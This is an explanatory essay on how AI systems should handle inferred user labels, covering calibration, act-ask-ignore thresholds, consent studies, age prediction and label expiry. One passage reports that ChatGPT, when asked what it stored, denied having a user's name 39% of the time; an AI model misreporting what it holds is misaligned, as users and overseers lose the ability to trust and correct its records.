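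Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis in which Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 176 results from 60 studies, with almost 6,000 learners. On average, beginners learned more with more assistance, while students with greater prior knowledge learned more with less. This crossover in the pooled results need not appear in every subject or lesson.

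In most such studies, students arrive with different amounts of knowledge, and the more knowledgeable ones may also be more able or motivated. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* reports an experiment that avoids this problem. The researchers made some of 93 students relative experts by randomly assigning them a better introduction to statistics, with extra examples and illustrations. The students then used a computer program with or without explanations. The reversal appeared when they applied what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it. This suggests that knowledge itself can cause the effect, and that whether it appears depends on the outcome measured.

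The timing of the test matters too. Sibley, Fabian and colleagues compared technology-supported adaptive teaching with ordinary teaching. Students in the adaptive classes did better on a later test but not on one right after the lessons. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the adaptation from that of the technology, so it is weaker evidence for the label than an experiment with a sham profile would be.

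How much a school gains also depends on its students. Suppose beginners score 70 with worked examples and 60 with problems, while advanced students score 80 with worked examples and 86 with problems. In the table, labels are assumed to be equally accurate for both groups.

| Share of advanced students | Gain with perfect labels | Accuracy needed for any gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 points | 63% |
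| 10% | 0.6 points | 94% |

A fairly rough test of prior knowledge would be good enough in the mixed class. But in the class of mostly beginners, even a good test could do more harm than good, because each beginner it mistakes for an advanced student loses ten points. The teacher there could give everyone worked examples instead.

A better generic lesson might also work as well as one adapted to the label. For example, a program could give every student the problem first, with a worked solution one click away. Students who know the method could ignore the solution, and beginners could open it. But some students might open it at once to save effort, and others might struggle for too long before opening it, so a trial should compare this lesson with one that adapts to each student's test results.

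If the adaptive lesson works better, the program has to keep testing. A successful lesson turns beginners into more advanced students, and the worked examples that helped them in the first week could hold them back in the third.

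## Deciding whether to use, confirm or discard a label

A trial shows whether acting on a label helps on average, but a running system has to choose what to do for each user. It can act on the label, ask the user whether it is right, or ignore it and give the generic response. The earlier checks rule out acting on some labels, such as "visual learner", at any level of confidence. For other labels, the choice depends on how likely the label is to be correct and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

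### Calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that labels given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To check this, a developer groups labels with similar scores and compares them with the criterion. If the system gave about 80% confidence to 200 labels and only 130 were correct, its accuracy on those labels is 65%.

Raw scores can greatly overstate how often a system's guesses are right. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone assistants that infer what a user wants from their actions on the screen, tested a system that carried out only the intentions it scored above a cutoff. With no cutoff, 31% of its guesses matched what the user wanted. With a cutoff of 0.80, it acted on only 14% of its guesses, and 44% of those matched. Higher-scored guesses were right more often, but anyone who read 0.80 as an 80% chance of a match would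 have greatly overestimated the system's accuracy.

Calibrated scores can also be useless. If 30% of users prefer short answers, a system that gives every user a 30% chance of preferring them is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which users do. Good overall calibration may hide differences between groups. Labels with 80% confidence could be right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time for native speakers and 65% of the time for an equal number of second-language writers.

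If the scores are close to calibrated above the cutoff, the developer can predict how often the system will be right when it acts. *When to Act* (2026), a paper on assistive robots, shows that this rate is at least the cutoff minus the calibration error. With a cutoff of 92% and an error of at most three points, at least 89% of the labels the system acts on will be right.

### Acting, asking or ignoring

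The computer scientist Eric Horvitz argued in 1999 that an assistant should weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting (quoted in Mutlu's university lecture on timing). He tested the idea in LookOut, an email assistant that decided when to offer help scheduling a meeting.

Suppose that acting on a label is worth 2 to the user if the label is right and costs 6 if it is wrong. Asking costs 0.5 for the interruption, and ignoring the label is worth 0. If p is the probability that the label is right, and users answer correctly, then:

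value of acting = 2p − 6(1 − p)

value of asking = 2p − 0.5

| Confidence | Act | Ask | Ignore | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −4.4 | −0.1 | 0 | Ignore |
| 50% | −2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | Ask |
| 80% | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0 | Ask |
| 95% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0 | Act |

Under these values, asking is better than ignoring the label above 25% confidence, where the expected benefit (2p) outweighs the burden of a question (0.5). Acting without asking is better than asking above about 92%, where the expected loss from a mistake falls below 0.5. At 80%, acting is better than doing nothing, but asking is better still. With its guesses at 44%, the phone assistant would do best to ask.

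The bands change with the stakes. In the next table, asking always costs 0.5.

| Label | Acting, if right | Acting, if wrong | Ignoring, if right | Ignore | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2 | −6 | 0 | Below 25% | 25% to 92% | Above 92% |
| "Prefers bullet points" | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | Below 33% | Never | Above 33% |
| "At risk of self-harm", if everyone answers truthfully | 2 | −6 | −100 | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to 92% | Above 92% |
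| "At risk of self-harm", if half of those at risk deny it | 2 | −6 | −100 | Below 1% | 1% to 10% | Above 10% |

A wrong guess about bullet points does no more harm than asking would, so the system should just try them. Asking about a lasting preference is often worthwhile, though, because the answer will be used many times. Over 20 replies, the benefit of a correct label rises to 20 and the harm from an uncorrected wrong one rises to 10, while the harm from asking stays at 0.5. Asking is then the best choice when the label has between a 2.5% and 95% chance of being right.

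For self-harm, ignoring a correct label does serious harm. *MICE for CATs* (2025), which deals with when a language model should carry out an action in other software, includes this fourth outcome in its general rule. The harm from missing someone lowers the threshold for asking, but if everyone answered truthfully, it would not lower the threshold for acting without asking. That second threshold drops to 10% only because some people at risk will say they are fine.

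These figures apply to a mild action, such as mentioning a crisis line. Alerting a parent is a stronger action and needs a higher threshold, because a false or unwelcome alert could stop a teenager from confiding in anyone. But the threshold shouldn't be so high that alerts fail when the danger is plain. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. They received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that alerts varied across four countries in another study, by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate.

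A system may need to treat two labels differently even when it is equally confident in both. *Vision* (2026) gives the example of a home assistant that adjusts the lights automatically when it has often seen the user's preference in the same situation, but only suggests the change when the situation is new. A guess based on what most people like may be right 80% of the time overall but wrong every evening for a user with unusual preferences, and a suggestion lets that user correct it.

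### Accurate, accepted and helpful

The calculation so far ignores whether the user has agreed to the inference or its use. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for assistants that offer help unprompted, weighs the benefits of helping against interruptions, questions, errors and lost privacy, but argues that even a large benefit can't make up for a lack of authorization. A developer therefore has to judge separately whether the label is accurate, whether the user accepts this use of it, and whether the use helps. A chatbot might correctly infer epilepsy from a user's questions about medication, and a warning about strobe lights might help, but the user may not want it drawing conclusions about their health at all.

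In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied the second judgment. They built a tool that drew inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories, and the users rated 215 of these inferences. Each participant picked about half of the ones they rated, and the tool added those it ranked as most sensitive.

Participants rated 166 of the inferences (77%) as accurate. Of those 166, they considered 23 not useful for the system to know and were uncomfortable with 15. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Another 22 inferences were inaccurate and made participants uncomfortable, including one that treated a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant. Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, rating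 their comfort at 1.74 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.82 for those that were neither.

Acceptance also depended on who would use the inference and for what.

| Use of the inference | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's provider improves future conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers choose ads | 2.58 |
| Outside tools take actions for the user | 2.34 |

A user who lets a system use a label in conversation has therefore not agreed to let it act on that label elsewhere. We can't tell from the ratings whether participants objected more to the recipient or to the use, because each question combined the two, and one participant had to ask what "third-party tools" meant. The sample was small, and participants were young and very familiar with AI. They also judged accuracy and usefulness themselves, so the study measured their beliefs about the inferences, not whether the inferences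 were true or would have helped.

*Personalization Double Binds*, a much larger study by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues at Cornell Tech, the University of Utah and Stanford, compared what people want with what chatbots do. It surveyed 1,200 Americans about 60 tasks, asking each person whether they would want personalization for 20 of them. The share who wanted it ranged from 66% for dinner ideas to 21% for help with Python code. In a separate field study, 800 people pasted 13 standard questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and sent back the answers.

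For most of the seven questions that appeared in both studies, the researchers found more personalization than people wanted, but for cuisines and dating apps they found less. For example, ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people. When it did personalize its answers, it sometimes guessed badly. It recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, two of whom were queer men.

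The finding of too much personalization is the less secure one. The researchers counted how many of a user's recommendations fell outside the five most common answers. Random variation in a language model's output would raise that count even if the model had no information about the user, but it can't explain the lack of variety in cuisines.

A person may want a system to use a label for some purposes but worry about its use for others. Black participants wanted personalization by race for 16.7% of questions, compared with 11.1% for White participants, but they were also more worried about stereotyping (6.4 versus 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 10). A single on/off setting for personalization doesn't let users accept a label for one purpose and refuse it for another.

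### Age prediction

Age is a useful contrast with personality or mood because it is real, changes on a known schedule and can be checked against a good criterion. Systems that infer age still make mistakes, and companies have had to decide how to handle those mistakes.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, ChatGPT has automatically placed users in a restricted teen version since August 2026 if they say they are 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. The estimate can override the birth date a user gave at registration. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age, which makes sense if exposing a child to harmful content is worse than restricting an adult.

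Such a policy can affect many adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. If 100 of 1,000 accounts belonged to minors and the system also misclassified 5% of adults (the 100 and the 5% are invented), it would identify 88 minors and miss 12. It would also put 45 adults in the teen version, where they would make up about a third of users.

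Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute registered ChatGPT accounts as adults, then told the chatbot they were 13. It acknowledged this, but the accounts stayed on the adult version throughout many days of testing. This suggests that plainly stating an age in conversation had little effect on how the accounts were classified. The result isn't an error rate, because the testers may have behaved unlike real 13-year-olds in other ways.

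When ChatGPT moves an adult to the teen version, they receive an email and can verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Verification uses a live selfie, an ID document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that it never receives the images, that Persona deletes them within seven days, and that age prediction stops once a user is verified. Users can also object by email to the use of their data for age prediction. But correcting the label means giving a company more personal information, which is the main complaint for many users, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

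The opposite mistake, treating a teenager as an adult, is harder to appeal. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that parents with a linked account receive a notice before teen protections end. If the system has the age wrong, parents can't verify the correct age themselves and have to persuade the teenager to do it.

Anthropic requires users of its chatbot, Claude, to be adults, so the same label triggers a harsher action. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports that the company said it would deactivate accounts it suspected of belonging to minors. Since an adult mislabeled as a minor would lose the whole account, the system should require more confidence before acting, or ask for proof of age first. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* offers an appeal form for people who think they wrongly lost an account. Anthropic's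 *Minimum age requirement access restriction* says that in certain US states, the app store supplies the user's age, so users have to correct mistakes there.

An appeal helps only people who can complete it. In *Help with age verification*, a post on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, Seamus (2026) described being flagged as a child on Claude and struggling with a check that required users to position their face for the camera. Developers should offer at least one way to appeal that doesn't require a camera, and should count how many people start an appeal but don't finish it.

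### Keeping labels current

A system should lower its confidence in a stored label as the label ages. Suppose it is 95% sure that a user prefers short answers, and that 3% of such preferences change each month. After two months its confidence is 89%, which is in the range for asking in the first example. After 44 months its confidence drops below 25%, and the system should ignore the label unless something has renewed it. "Is under 18" can expire on a known date, and "has a cough" should expire within weeks. Several participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted inferences from a single task to disappear when the task ended.

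Users can correct labels only if they know about them. In a spring 2025 field study by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, 68% of the ChatGPT users asked didn't know that it saved memories, including 55% of those who had saved memories. A lack of corrections is therefore poor evidence that labels are right. Asking ChatGPT what information it had wasn't reliable either. When users had put their name in its custom instructions, it denied having the name 39% of the time.

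People may also accept a wrong label, as they do with vague personality descriptions. If users confirm 20% of the wrong labels they see, the range in which asking is best shrinks from 25%–92% to 53%–90%. A neutral question ("How long should answers be?") is safer than a leading one ("You prefer short answers, right?"). Users may also change their behavior to match a label, as students did with falsely assigned learning styles. Their later behavior then seems to confirm the label, so the developer should test it on users who haven't seen it.

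A correction should last, so a chatbot that deletes the label "is anxious" on request should not infer it again a week later. Keeping a note that the user rejected the label could prevent this, but the note would also record a sensitive guess. Blocking a whole category, such as inferences about mental health, avoids storing the guess.

For each label, the system should log its origin, confidence and expiry date, the model and prompt versions, the permitted uses, what the system did and how the user responded. Recording the versions lets developers find the labels that need retesting after a model change. The log should also include a small random sample of labels that the system would otherwise have ignored. If the system only asks users about labels it scores above 25%, nobody will find out whether the labels it scores at 10% are right half the time. The logs contain personal information,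 so they need an expiry date too.

### A right to reasonable inferences

All of this depends on the developer choosing to do it. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European data protection law gives people much less control over what companies infer about them than over the data they provide. They proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences, which they defined as those that either invade privacy or could damage a reputation, and that are also hard to verify but affect important decisions.

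Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. To use the label "anxious user", the company would need evidence that the label is valid and a reason for using it in that decision.

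Wachter and Mittelstadt want companies to justify an inference up front, because a person can't easily prove that a prediction about their future behavior is false. One objection is that existing law already requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected, but that works only for facts that can be checked, such as a birth date. Wachter and Mittelstadt also discuss how companies may refuse to explain their methods by claiming trade secrecy. A regulator could examine the evidence confidentially, but the person affected would then have to rely on the regulator's judgment.

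"Reasonable" is also a vague standard. A method that is right 80% of the time might be reasonable for choosing an ad and unreasonable for refusing a loan, and even a method that is reliable across a population can be wrong about the person who challenges its inference. The proposal would not cover most of the labels a chatbot stores. "Prefers short answers" is not high-risk, and even "anxious user" may fall outside the right if it changes only the tone of a reply. Yet thousands of such replies could affect someone more than one formal decision.
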